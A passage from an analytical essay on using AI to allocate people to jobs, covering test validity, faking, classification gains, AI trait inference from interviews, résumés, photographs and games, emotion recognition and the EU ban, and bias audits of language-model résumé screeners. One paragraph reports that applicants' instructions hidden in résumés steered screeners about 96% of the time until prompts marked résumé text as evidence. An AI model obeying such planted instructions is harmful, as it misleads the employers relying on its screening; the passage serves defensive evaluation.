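The figures so far mostly describe how well tests predict supervisors' ratings, but a supervisor may not see much of the work or may like some people more. Cucina and Hayes show that ability tests predict ratings much less well than they predict results on *hands-on tests*, in which workers perform tasks from the job while a trained observer records which steps they get right. Using one older set of studies, they calculate that ability correlates at 0.49 with hands-on tests and 0.27 with ratings. In Project A, a large US Army research programme, ability correlated at 0.63 with core technical proficiency, but at only 0.15 with a measure based on ratings by supervisors and peers.

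Sackett and colleagues reply that hands-on tests measure how well people can work for a short time under observation. A soldier who repairs a radio perfectly in front of an examiner may be careless about it for the rest of the year. Cucina and Hayes doubt that performance on these tests differs so sharply from everyday performance, since researchers often tell participants that the results are only for research, which gives them less reason to try their hardest. Sackett and colleagues do accept that ability probably matters for learning a job and for doing its technical parts.

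An employer can choose how to measure performance by deciding what it wants from its staff. An allocator would need a measure for every occupation, and correlations between test scores and performance can't show which measure is right. The choice would change who went where. For example, an allocator would send more people with high ability scores into nursing if it scored nurses on technical skill than if it scored them on patience with frightened patients.

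### Interests, satisfaction and staying

Career advisers have used questionnaires about interests since the 1940s to help people find satisfying work. The University of Houston's *Job Interest Not a Big Predictor of Job Satisfaction* describes a 2020 meta-analysis by Kevin Hoff, Chelsea Song and colleagues, which found that people whose jobs matched their interests tended to be only slightly more satisfied. Hoff saw more value in using the questionnaires to steer people into work that they will do well and that will pay them more.

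Part of the weakness may lie in how researchers measure a match. *Misfit matters* notes that earlier studies rarely distinguished a job that offers too little of something from one that offers too much. An animal lover in an office with no animals and an indifferent person in a kennel could get the same low score for fit, although the first has too little contact with animals and the second too much. Asking workers directly whether they fit their jobs creates a different problem. Kristof-Brown and colleagues (2005) warn that studies of fit vary in their risk of *common method bias*, which can arise when the same person reports both the fit and the outcome. Someone in a good mood may say both that the job suits them and that they like it, so the two answers can correlate even if fit doesn't cause satisfaction.

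These studies describe people who mostly chose their own jobs, and that would be true even if they measured fit perfectly. People who dread accounting rarely become accountants, so the data leave out those who would be unhappiest in the job. This is range restriction again, and it makes interests look less important than they would be if people were assigned to jobs. An allocator that ignored interests because they barely predict satisfaction today would put people into jobs they now avoid, and interests could then predict satisfaction much better.

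Interests predict job performance to some extent. Their estimated validity rose from 0.10 to 0.24, and HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* attributes the increase to newer studies that measure how well a person's interests fit the particular job. But results vary so much between studies that the lower end of the 80% range is slightly below zero. *Interest congruence and performance* describes two meta-analyses that both found that interests predict performance but disagreed on how much the *match* between interests and job predicts it. An allocator would depend on the match because it has to choose between jobs for the same person.

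There is less evidence on predicting how long people stay in a job. The firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied kept workers longer after they started testing applicants, so tests can help with this too. But interviews predict how long people stay less well than they predict performance. An allocator designed to keep people in their jobs longer would therefore need different tests from one designed to improve performance, and one designed to make people happy might need different tests again.

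### Faking

A personality questionnaire might ask whether someone finishes what they start, and anyone who wants the job knows which answer the employer is looking for. Exaggerated answers distort the ranking of applicants when some people exaggerate more than others. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

Suppose that 100 people apply for ten posts, and the employer hires the ten with the highest conscientiousness scores. Eighty applicants answer honestly and 20 inflate their scores by one standard deviation. If the two groups are equally conscientious, the inflaters would take between five and six of the ten posts on average, despite being a fifth of the applicants. The inflaters hired would average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in actual conscientiousness, compared with 2.0 for the honest applicants hired. Faking does more harm when the employer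 hires a smaller share of applicants. If it hired 50 people instead of ten, the inflaters would take only about a third of the posts.

The average validity of 0.21 for conscientiousness may not fully reflect the harm from faking, and so may be too high for a test that decides who gets hired. Most validity studies test current employees, who usually have little to gain from exaggerating. Sackett and colleagues note that applicants and current employees have different incentives to fake, and that many meta-analyses do not separate the two groups.

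If people were assigned to jobs, they would also have reason to do badly on tests on purpose, as Ana would on anything that looked like surveying. Ability tests would be vulnerable to this as well, because even though nobody can fake knowing the answer to a hard geometry question, anyone who knows it can pretend not to.

### Who gets in and who goes where

Almost all the validity figures above come from studies of *selection*, in which an employer hiring nurses, for example, wants the best applicants and can leave the rest to other employers. An allocator faces a problem of *classification*, because it has to give everyone a job and decide which one.

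Classification depends on how each person's predicted scores differ between jobs. In the example of Ana and Ben, moving Ana from nursing to surveying loses one point and moving Ben the other way gains four, so the total rises by three even though Ana is the better nurse. Adding five points to both of her scores would widen her lead over Ben in nursing but leave the assignment unchanged. Her wishes affect the assignment only if the allocator gives them a value. If it valued keeping her in the job she wants at more than three points, it would leave her in nursing.

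Differences between predictions are also harder to get right than the predictions themselves. The three-point gain depends on four predictions, so if each has a typical error of one point and the errors are independent, the gain has a typical error of two points. Suppose the allocator assigns two random people to two jobs, using predictions that correlate with performance at 0.3 in each job, a realistic level of validity. If performance in the two jobs is as strongly correlated as the predictions for them are, the allocator will pick the better of the two possible arrangements about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

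The psychologist Hubert Brogden worked out the average gain for larger numbers of people and jobs. In the simple case treated by Brogden (1959), in *Efficiency of Classification as a Function of Number of Jobs*, it is

gain = *R* × √(1 − *r*) × *E*

Here *R* is the validity of the predictions in each job, and *r* is the correlation between a person's predicted performances in different jobs. *E* is the average of the highest of *m* independent draws from a standard bell curve, where *m* is the number of jobs. The gain over random assignment is measured in standard deviations of performance.

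The formula follows from splitting each prediction into a general part and a job-specific part. The general part raises or lowers a person's predictions for all jobs equally, so it can't affect which job is best for them. The size of the job-specific part is proportional to √(1 − *r*). Sending each person to the job with their highest prediction means picking the largest of their *m* job-specific parts, which is where *E* comes from. In the simple case, all jobs are equally important and equally predictable, every pair of jobs has the same *r*, and each job has the same number of places.

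With five jobs, *E* is about 1.16, and the gains are:

| Validity (*R*) | Predictions correlate at 0.8 across jobs | Predictions correlate at 0.95 across jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.16 would move an average worker from the 50th percentile of performance to about the 56th, and a gain of 0.08 to about the 53rd. The gain would grow slowly as the number of jobs increased. With 100 jobs, a validity of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 0.34, but nobody has validated tests for how the same people would perform in 100 different jobs.

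Selection seems to gain far more from the same predictions. An employer that uses a test with a validity of 0.3 to hire the top fifth of applicants gets workers who are on average 0.42 standard deviations better than random hires. But the applicants it rejects, who are worse than average by this measure, will work elsewhere. If the trait being tested helped equally in every job and all jobs mattered equally, other employers would lose exactly what this one gained. Much of what a firm gains from a good hiring test may therefore be no gain to an economy in which everyone works.

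A general trait can still help an allocator if it matters more in some jobs than in others. In the critics' uncorrected figures, ability correlates with performance at 0.32 in professional and managerial jobs and 0.13 in unskilled ones. Suppose half the jobs are of each kind, and an allocator gives the professional jobs to everyone with above-average ability. Average performance would rise by about 0.08 standard deviations, or about 0.14 on the critics' corrected figures. The gain would be larger if good work were worth more in professional jobs, as it may well be. But this allocator would rank everyone on a single scale rather than find each person's niche, and the people at the bottom, who would get the unskilled jobs, might also have done better as professionals than as labourers.

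Armed forces have long experience of classification because they have to find a job for nearly everyone they accept. The US military helps decide who can enlist with the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of mathematics and verbal skills. It then helps decide where recruits can go with *aptitude composites*, which combine scores from several tests in different ways for different kinds of job. Cucina and Hayes report a meta-analysis of hands-on tests from four US military branches in which the enlistment test had a validity of 0.44 and the composites 0.55.

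These are good predictions by the standards of the field, and the composites' advantage suggests that specific aptitudes may be worth measuring. But the composites could also predict better because they use more tests and so measure general ability better. To show that they help with classification, researchers would have to find that the composite for mechanics predicts mechanics' work better than the composite for clerks does, and the reverse for clerks' work. Cucina and Hayes also cite a study in which general ability predicted results across ten Navy training schools with a validity of about 0.55. That helps the Navy decide whom to train, but not which of the ten schools a recruit should attend.

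Validity studies of this kind also follow people in the jobs they got. They can show which mechanics did well, but not how the same people would have done as cooks. The forces could find out by randomly assigning some recruits among the jobs they qualify for.

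## Inferring traits and emotions from words, faces, voices and games

Conventional tests predict job performance only modestly, and each person has to take them. Premise 3 is that AI can get the same information from things people do or produce anyway, such as an interview or a profile picture. If so, an allocator could score a whole workforce without testing anyone.

### From a recording to a forecast

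Suppose Ana records a video interview for the nursing post. Software turns the recording into *features*, which are numbers such as how many words she used, how loudly she spoke and how much she smiled. A statistical model then weights the features and adds them to produce a score for conscientiousness. Its developers set the weights using earlier interviews with people whose conscientiousness they had measured some other way. Someone then treats Ana's score as a forecast of how well she would nurse. A language model can score the transcript without a list of features, but its score needs the same evidence to support it.

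That evidence has three parts. Ana should get roughly the same score if she repeats the interview next week. The score should agree with an established measure of conscientiousness, and more closely than with measures of other traits. Otherwise, it may be measuring something like fluency. Finally, people with higher scores should do better work.

Weak links in this chain compound. If a score is related to performance only through the trait, then

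correlation of score with performance = (score with trait) × (trait with performance)

For example, if the score has a correlation of 0.4 with conscientiousness, and conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance, the score has a correlation of 0.08 with performance. An employer who hired the higher scorer of two random applicants would then pick the better performer about 53% of the time, compared with 56% using a direct measure of conscientiousness and 50% by tossing a coin.

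The gain from allocating people to jobs would shrink in the same proportion. In Brogden's five-job case, replacing conventional tests with inferred scores that correlate with them at 0.4 would reduce the gain from 0.16 standard deviations to about 0.06.

The formula fails if the score picks up something else that matters at work. An interview score might reflect how clearly someone explains things, which could help a nurse however conscientious she is. It might also reflect an accent that supervisors dislike. The correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 alone are consistent with any correlation between the score and performance from −0.82 to 0.98. So a developer who has shown that a score agrees with a personality test still has to check it against people's performance at work.

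A developer could also skip the trait and train a model to predict job performance directly, so that only the last link, the one to performance, matters. But that requires performance records for every job the system covers. Collecting them is manageable for one call centre but would be a huge undertaking for an allocator with hundreds of occupations.

### Video interviews

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) published a test of most of this chain in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*. They collected 1,073 mock interviews from students and online workers, in three sets with different questions. Software extracted the words, the sound of the voice and 19 kinds of facial movement. The psychologists then trained one group of models to predict how interviewees rated their own personalities, and another to predict how observers rated them from the videos. A fourth set of 99 people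 did two interviews each, to test reliability.

| Average correlation across the Big Five traits | Models of observers' ratings | Models of self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| With the ratings of new people from the same set | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| With the ratings of people in the other sets | 0.37 | about 0.08 |
| Between the same person's two interviews | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The models of self-ratings hardly worked at all. The models of observers' ratings did much better, and they kept nearly all their accuracy when the interview questions changed. But a reliability of 0.50 is low for a decision about someone's job. It also caps how well a score can correlate with anything else, at √0.50, or about 0.71. (The correlations with ratings already include this loss, so there is no need to subtract it again.)

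The results behind these averages vary widely by trait. Extraversion is easy to see, and the models' scores for it correlated at 0.64 with observers' ratings in the other sets. Emotional stability is harder to see, and when two models built from different sets of interviews scored the same people on different occasions, their scores for it correlated at only 0.05. One vendor's software could therefore rate an applicant as calm while another's rates the same person as anxious.

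The models predicted observers' ratings of conscientiousness fairly well, but those ratings correlated at only 0.09 with interviewees' ratings of themselves. Either the observers or the interviewees were mostly wrong, or they were judging different things. Hickman and colleagues point out that people may be poor judges of their own traits when those traits reflect well on them, so the observers could be closer to the truth. The observers could also have been responding to how polished the interviewees sounded. In all three conscientiousness models, saying more and using longer words raised the score, which applicants could easily exploit.

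Evidence about performance could help settle the matter, but the study had only self-reported grades and admission test scores. In one set, two models' conscientiousness scores correlated with high school grades at 0.11 and 0.21, and with college grades at 0.11 and 0.04. None of the interviewees was applying for a real job.

The best results for automated interviews come from systems that score job skills instead of personality. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by researchers mostly from the vendor HireVue, tested scores for competencies such as communication, designed to apply across roles and organizations. Reliability was better, at about 0.72, and in five organizations the scores correlated with job performance at about 0.24 before any correction. That is three times the 0.08 in the example and comparable to some conventional tests. Independent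 researchers should replicate the result, since HireVue sells the product. The competencies also overlapped a good deal, so the scores may be more useful to an employer choosing among applicants than to an allocator choosing among jobs.

Cognitive ability seems to show mainly in what people say. *Are automated video interviews smart enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) found that words predicted it best, and that adding voice and facial movement did not improve the predictions.

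### Changing the file and getting a new personality

Some commercial tools infer personality from a résumé or an online profile, without an interview. *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of two of them, Crystal and Humantic AI, conducted between November 2020 and September 2021 with materials from 94 volunteers. The researchers changed one thing at a time and correlated the scores from before and after each change. They took a correlation of 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals.

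| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn profile scored again 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

(The ranges cover the different traits. Humantic AI's figures in the third row come from only 27 people, whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn.)

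Some of these score changes are less damning than others, because people update their profiles over several months and a profile contains different material from a résumé. But the vendors let employers rank one candidate's résumé against another's profile, so the scores had to be comparable. Saving a résumé as a PDF changes nothing about the applicant, so it should not change the score.

The audit also found that Humantic AI permanently linked a LinkedIn address and an email address once it had seen them in the same document, a fault that nobody would find by looking at the scores. When the researchers then submitted résumés that were blank except for the email address, the tool returned the LinkedIn user's personality scores. In one case, it linked an applicant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of one of their references.

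These results describe the two tools as they were in 2021, and both may have changed since. Newer systems mostly use general language models, which raise the same questions about stability and accuracy.

### Language models as judges of character

A language model can estimate someone's traits from ordinary text without special training. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred Big Five traits from Facebook posts, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with people's ratings of themselves. In another study, ChatGPT-4's estimates from written text correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40, but the model's ratings of its own confidence had little relation to its accuracy. This is a serious problem if such estimates are used to allocate jobs, because the confidence ratings would do little to show which estimates are unreliable.

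Real conversations have given slightly worse results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and compared estimates from GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model with scores on a short personality questionnaire. The models gave much the same estimates when run again, but the highest correlation with the questionnaire was 0.27. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) also tried fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of the task), but its correlations stayed below 0.26.

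These models have roughly the opposite problem from the video systems of 2021. Their scores are consistent but miss most of what the questionnaire measures. With a correlation of 0.27 between the models' scores and the questionnaire, and a validity of 0.21 for conscientiousness, the scores would correlate with job performance at about 0.06.

Some of the shortfall comes from the questionnaire, which had only ten items, two for each trait, so its scores are noisy. People who know someone well don't agree closely with that person's self-description either. Co-workers' ratings of a colleague typically correlate at 0.30 to 0.41 with the colleague's own, and a model comes fairly close to that from a single conversation.

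More capable models may do better, especially if they can ask their own questions, but no model can recover information that a conversation doesn't contain. To assess conscientiousness, a model conducting an interview can ask what happened the last time someone missed a deadline, whereas a model given only a transcript has to use whatever came up.

### Language models as résumé screeners

Screening a résumé looks easier than judging character because the relevant facts are on the page. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested whether language models can judge those facts correctly. For each of 186 job advertisements, they generated a résumé that met the requirements, then made better versions by adding preferred qualifications and worse ones by removing required qualifications. In every pair, one candidate had all the other's qualifications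 and more, so there was a right answer. The models could choose either candidate or declare a tie.

| Correct choices | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% to 93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% to 90% | 98% to 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% to 59% | 86% to 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% to 50% | 76% to 88% |

(The ranges reflect which of two language models wrote the résumés.)

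Most of the errors were ties. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the weaker candidate in only about 7% of its errors, or fewer than one pair in 100. Some ties also seem reasonable, since many recruiters would treat two applicants as equal if one lacked only a minor preferred skill. A tie does little harm if a person then looks at both résumés, but more if the software must still rank them.

The models were worse at recognizing real ties. When two résumés listed the same qualifications in different words, along with hints of the candidates' race or gender, most models still picked one more than 10% of the time. Some models' explanations cited "better formatting" even though the formatting was similar. Accuracy also fell by an average of 9 percentage points when Castleman and colleagues started from real résumés, which are messier than generated ones.

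In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used the same approach on four newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked the models for judgments in six ways. The form of the question made a large difference. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first.

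Scoring each résumé separately from 0 to 100 avoids the problem of order, and these scores responded best to changes in qualifications. But scores from different models aren't directly comparable. The cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. Removing three required skills from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. When asked to check the requirements one by one, the models caught between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the missing ones.

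Applicants can also put instructions to the screener in their résumés. With no safeguards, such instructions worked about 96% of the time. Telling the model who may change the rules, and marking the résumé text as evidence, cut that to below 6%. Roy and colleagues therefore argue that a good model can perform badly in a poor set-up, so an employer should test the whole set-up, including the prompts and permissions.

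Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But both test whether a model can read a résumé, and "validity" in the first study's title means picking the candidate with more of the listed qualifications. An employer would still need to know whether those qualifications predict good work. The estimates for the Fortune 500 firm in *Hiring as Exploration* are more directly relevant to that question, although they mostly concern who would be hired.

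### Photographs

The boldest claims concern faces. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) ran about 96,900 LinkedIn photographs of American MBA graduates through an algorithm that estimates the Big Five personality traits from a single picture. Its developers had trained it on volunteers' photographs and personality questionnaires. In the developers' own tests, its estimates correlated with the volunteers' answers at 0.14 to 0.36. If an estimate predicted job performance only through the trait it measures, its correlation with performance would be 0.03 to 0.07.

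Yet the scores were associated with people's careers. The economists ranked graduates by how favourable the personality inferred from their photograph was for pay. The predicted gap in first-job pay between the top and bottom fifths was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. After controls for business school, race, attractiveness, age and features of the photograph, the gap was 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. The controlled gap for men was a little larger than the pay gap between Black and white men in the sample.

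The pay figures are a data company's estimates based on job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, not actual salaries. The photographs therefore predict what sort of job people got, but can't show who earned more than a colleague in the same post. Most of the variation in careers also remained unexplained.

A photograph could also predict a career without revealing personality. If recruiters favour people who look confident, those people will get better jobs whatever their personality. The economists list genes, hormones and other people's reactions as ways that faces and personality could become linked. They controlled for attractiveness as measured by software, but recruiters may also respond to other things in a picture, such as expensive clothes or professional photography. Photographs taken about eight years apart gave closely matching scores. This shows that the scores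 are reliable, but stable facial features could produce matching scores without reflecting personality.

*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* places this kind of work in the tradition of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* made a similar comparison about the MBA study. This history is a good reason for suspicion, though it doesn't show whether a correlation is real. The stronger objection is that a real correlation may reflect how people treat someone because of their face, and an allocator that used it would repeat that treatment while labelling its effects a trait.

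Guenzel and colleagues say they do not advocate using the method to screen workers. They call it a very basic form of statistical discrimination, since people can hardly change their faces, and someone who worked to become more conscientious might get no credit for it. The abstract of their 2026 version adds that people earn more when the personality inferred from their photo suits their occupation, which is the kind of job-specific information an allocator would need. But this finding is ambiguous in the same way, because sales managers may simply hire people who look like salespeople.

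### Games

In an assessment game, software records measures such as reaction times, errors and willingness to take risks, and a model turns them into scores. Some of these games are ability tests in a more enjoyable form. Landers, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) designed games to measure ability and compared them with conventional tests in *Theory-Driven Game-Based Assessment of General Cognitive Ability*. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.97 after allowing for measurement error, which makes them almost interchangeable. Game scores also correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.29, but only 49 workers had ratings, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.5.

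This is the best evidence here that any method agrees with an established measure, and it comes from games that psychologists built to measure a particular trait. It doesn't carry over to a game that infers, say, generosity from how someone splits imaginary money, so the developer of such a game would need separate evidence. Landers also audited HireVue's video and game assessments, comparing the company's methods with professional best practice, and HireVue (2021) published a summary. But good methods don't by themselves show how well a particular game predicts performance in a particular job.

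Guenzel and colleagues note that a web search for "Pymetrics walkthrough" brings up detailed instructions for showing a desirable personality in games that major employers of MBA graduates have used. Vendors sometimes present such games as harder to fake than questionnaires.

### From an expression to a feeling

Traits are supposed to last, whereas an emotion may pass in seconds. Using software that is meant to read emotions in an interview involves three inferences. The software detects an expression, such as a raised lip corner, and then infers a feeling, such as happiness. Someone then infers from that feeling that the applicant would suit the job. The first inference can be reliable even if the other two are not.

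*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed evidence on whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and whether they make that face only then. The answer to both was mostly no. In the studies reviewed, adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry. They also scowled when they were not angry, for example when concentrating.

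Suppose, using invented figures, that job applicants are angry in 5% of the moments that interview software analyses, and scowl in 30% of those moments. In the other 95%, they scowl 10% of the time because they are thinking hard. Only about one scowl in seven (0.015 out of 0.110) would then come from anger, so software that labelled every scowl as anger would be wrong about six times in seven, even if it detected scowls perfectly.

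How people read a face also depends on their culture. Most people in Western countries see a wide-eyed, gasping face as afraid, but many Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see it as threatening. Barrett and colleagues concluded that companies were asking the wrong question by trying to read feelings from facial movements without regard to context.

Later evidence has mostly supported the doubts about the link between facial expressions and feelings. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of six basic emotions. On average, the full predicted expression appeared with the emotion only 13% of the time, or 23% including partial expressions. The strength of an expression correlated at about 0.30 with the strength of the reported feeling. So faces carry some information about feelings, but too little to be sure what one person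 feels at a given moment.

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on the other side. The study used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to go with particular situations, such as weddings or fireworks. About 70% of the pattern was common to 12 regions of the world, which is good evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs. However, the software had learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The study therefore links faces to situations, not to feelings. Nearly everyone tries to smile in a job interview, so a smile there does little to distinguish one candidate from another.

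The third inference would be doubtful even if the second worked. Ana may be nervous because she badly wants the nursing job, and her nerves in front of a camera are weak evidence of how she would behave with a frightened patient. An employer would need to show, separately for each kind of work, that emotions in the interview predict performance on the job.

Developers have partly accepted this argument. Hickman and colleagues cited Barrett's review when they chose to use raw facial movements instead of labels such as "angry". According to Guenzel and colleagues, HireVue had said its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality traits. In January 2021 the company went further than Hickman and colleagues and announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said that language now provided most of the predictive information and that visual analysis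 added little. It continued to score what applicants said. The decision followed years of public criticism, so the science may not have been the only reason.

### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety purposes. The Act's preamble gives reasons close to Barrett's: expressions vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person. The Act doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions, so an employer may use a system that detects when a pilot is getting tired. A system may also detect a smile, as long as it doesn't infer a feeling from it.

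The article mentions the workplace but not job applicants, who don't work there yet. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering recruitment too. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. But the Commission's reading makes sense, because applicants are in an even weaker position to object than employees.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and the Commission applies the same limit to the ban. It therefore prohibits a system from inferring Ana's enthusiasm from her tone of voice, but not from the text of her cover letter. The ban also does not clearly stop an employer from estimating her conscientiousness from her photograph, because conscientiousness is a personality trait rather than an emotion. Other rules on hiring software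 and personal data may still apply.

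## Bias between groups, and repeated rejection by the same model

Premise 4 is that an AI's errors fall fairly. With correlations as low as those in the last two sections, an allocator would make many errors. They could fall mostly on one group, such as older workers, or, because many employers use the same model, repeatedly on the same person.

### Three kinds of unfairness

People use the word "bias" for at least three different problems in hiring.

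*Unequal treatment* occurs when a system judges two applicants differently even though they are alike in everything relevant to the job. For example, it might accept a résumé with the name Emily and reject the same résumé with the name Lakisha.

*Adverse impact* occurs when a selection procedure passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another, whatever the intent. A warehouse that requires applicants to lift 40 kilograms will hire fewer women, even though they all take the same test.

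*Unequal accuracy* occurs when a system makes mistakes more often about one group than another. An automated interview that misjudges people who stammer will reject a larger share of the good workers among them than among fluent speakers.

A researcher can test for unequal treatment by changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the decision changes. Measuring adverse impact requires the pass rates of real applicants. Measuring unequal accuracy requires records of how well people did the job, which employers don't have for the people they rejected. Most published audits of language models test only for unequal treatment, which is the easiest of the three to study.

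American law on adverse impact goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power had kept Black workers at a North Carolina power station in its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company began to require a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Far fewer Black applicants could meet these requirements, and white employees who had never met them were doing the same jobs well. The Court held that the Act forbids such requirements, even if the employer meant no harm, unless they are related to the job.

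In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines that included a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact, the *four-fifths rule*. If a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants pass a test and 45 of 100 Black applicants do. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

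A low ratio can also arise by chance, so analysts usually check whether the gap is statistically significant. With a combined pass rate of 0.525,

z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.12

This is above 1.96, the usual threshold, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. If only 20 people from each group had applied and each group's pass rate had stayed the same, z would be 0.95, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

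An employer can defend a test that falls short by showing that it is related to the job. But Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that a 2025 presidential order called liability for adverse impact into question, and that the order's effects are unclear.

### Why the three conflict

A system can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another, even if its designers do nothing wrong. Suppose 300 people from each of two groups take a test, and 180 people in group A and 120 in group B would do the job well by the employer's measure. In both groups, 80% of those who pass would do well, as would 20% of those who fail.

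| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 200 | 100 |
| Pass, and would do well | 160 | 80 |
| Fail, but would do well | 20 | 40 |
| Share of good workers who fail | 11% | 33% |

Everyone takes the same test with the same cutoff, so there is no unequal treatment. A pass means the same thing in both groups. But the ratio of pass rates is only 0.5, and a good worker in group B is three times as likely to fail as a good worker in group A.

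The employer could lower the cutoff for group B, but would then treat people with equal scores differently. Even a perfect test would pass 180 people from one group and 120 from the other, a ratio of 0.67. If the groups' measured outcomes differ, an imperfect test can't predict those outcomes equally well in both groups, for people who pass and for people who fail, and also wrongly pass and wrongly fail people at the same rates in both.

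Those outcomes may be wrong. If supervisors underrate people in group B, more than 120 of those people would actually do well. A model trained on the supervisors' ratings would learn to underrate group B too, and an accuracy check that used the same ratings would not reveal the problem. So an allocator has to decide which kind of fairness to give up, and may have to base that decision on unreliable outcomes.

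### The human baseline

The best-known failure of hiring software is a tool Amazon built and then abandoned. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Its developers had trained it on a decade of résumés, most of them from men. They could correct for that word, but could not rule out that the tool had other ways of telling men from women.

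Any such tool is an alternative to human employers, who also discriminate. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Roughly a quarter got a response, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of one by 2.1 percentage points. But *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites the finding that 21% of the firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias. A Black applicant who faced prejudice at one firm therefore had a good chance of fairer treatment at the next.

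### Changing the name for a language model

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar experiment on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 American postings for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

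The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap among human recruiters. Gao and colleagues compare it with a human gap of 1.6 points, which is adjusted for differences between employers. Of the 13 later models, four showed no significant gap and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

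Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from *post-training*, the further training that turns a text-continuing model into a usable assistant. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested this more directly by comparing ten open models before and after post-training. On average, post-training moved decisions 1.1 to 1.5 points towards Black and female applicants. But two models produced nearly all of the shift on race, so post-training does not seem to affect every model in the same way.

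A small average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. The small Llama model with the 3.01-point gap gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because some favoured the Black name and others the White one. A model with no average gap could still decide many individual cases by the applicant's name.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of instability in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, using eight versions of each résumé that differed only in the name. Each summary gave facts in three sentences and explained in a fourth how well the applicant suited the job. GPT-4o mini then scored applicants from 1 to 10 based on the summaries written by one of the models, Gemma.

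When GPT-4o mini read the original résumés, it consistently scored some race and gender groups higher than others. When it read only the fourth sentence of the summary, these group differences disappeared, but the share of résumés whose scores differed by at least two points depending on the name rose from 5.4% to 14.0%. An audit that compared only group averages would have counted the change as an improvement.

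In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the wording of the fourth sentence a lot, rerunning the model with the same name also changed it a lot. An employer could therefore find most of these cases by running the model twice on each résumé, without knowing anyone's race, and have a person review them.

### Why audits disagree

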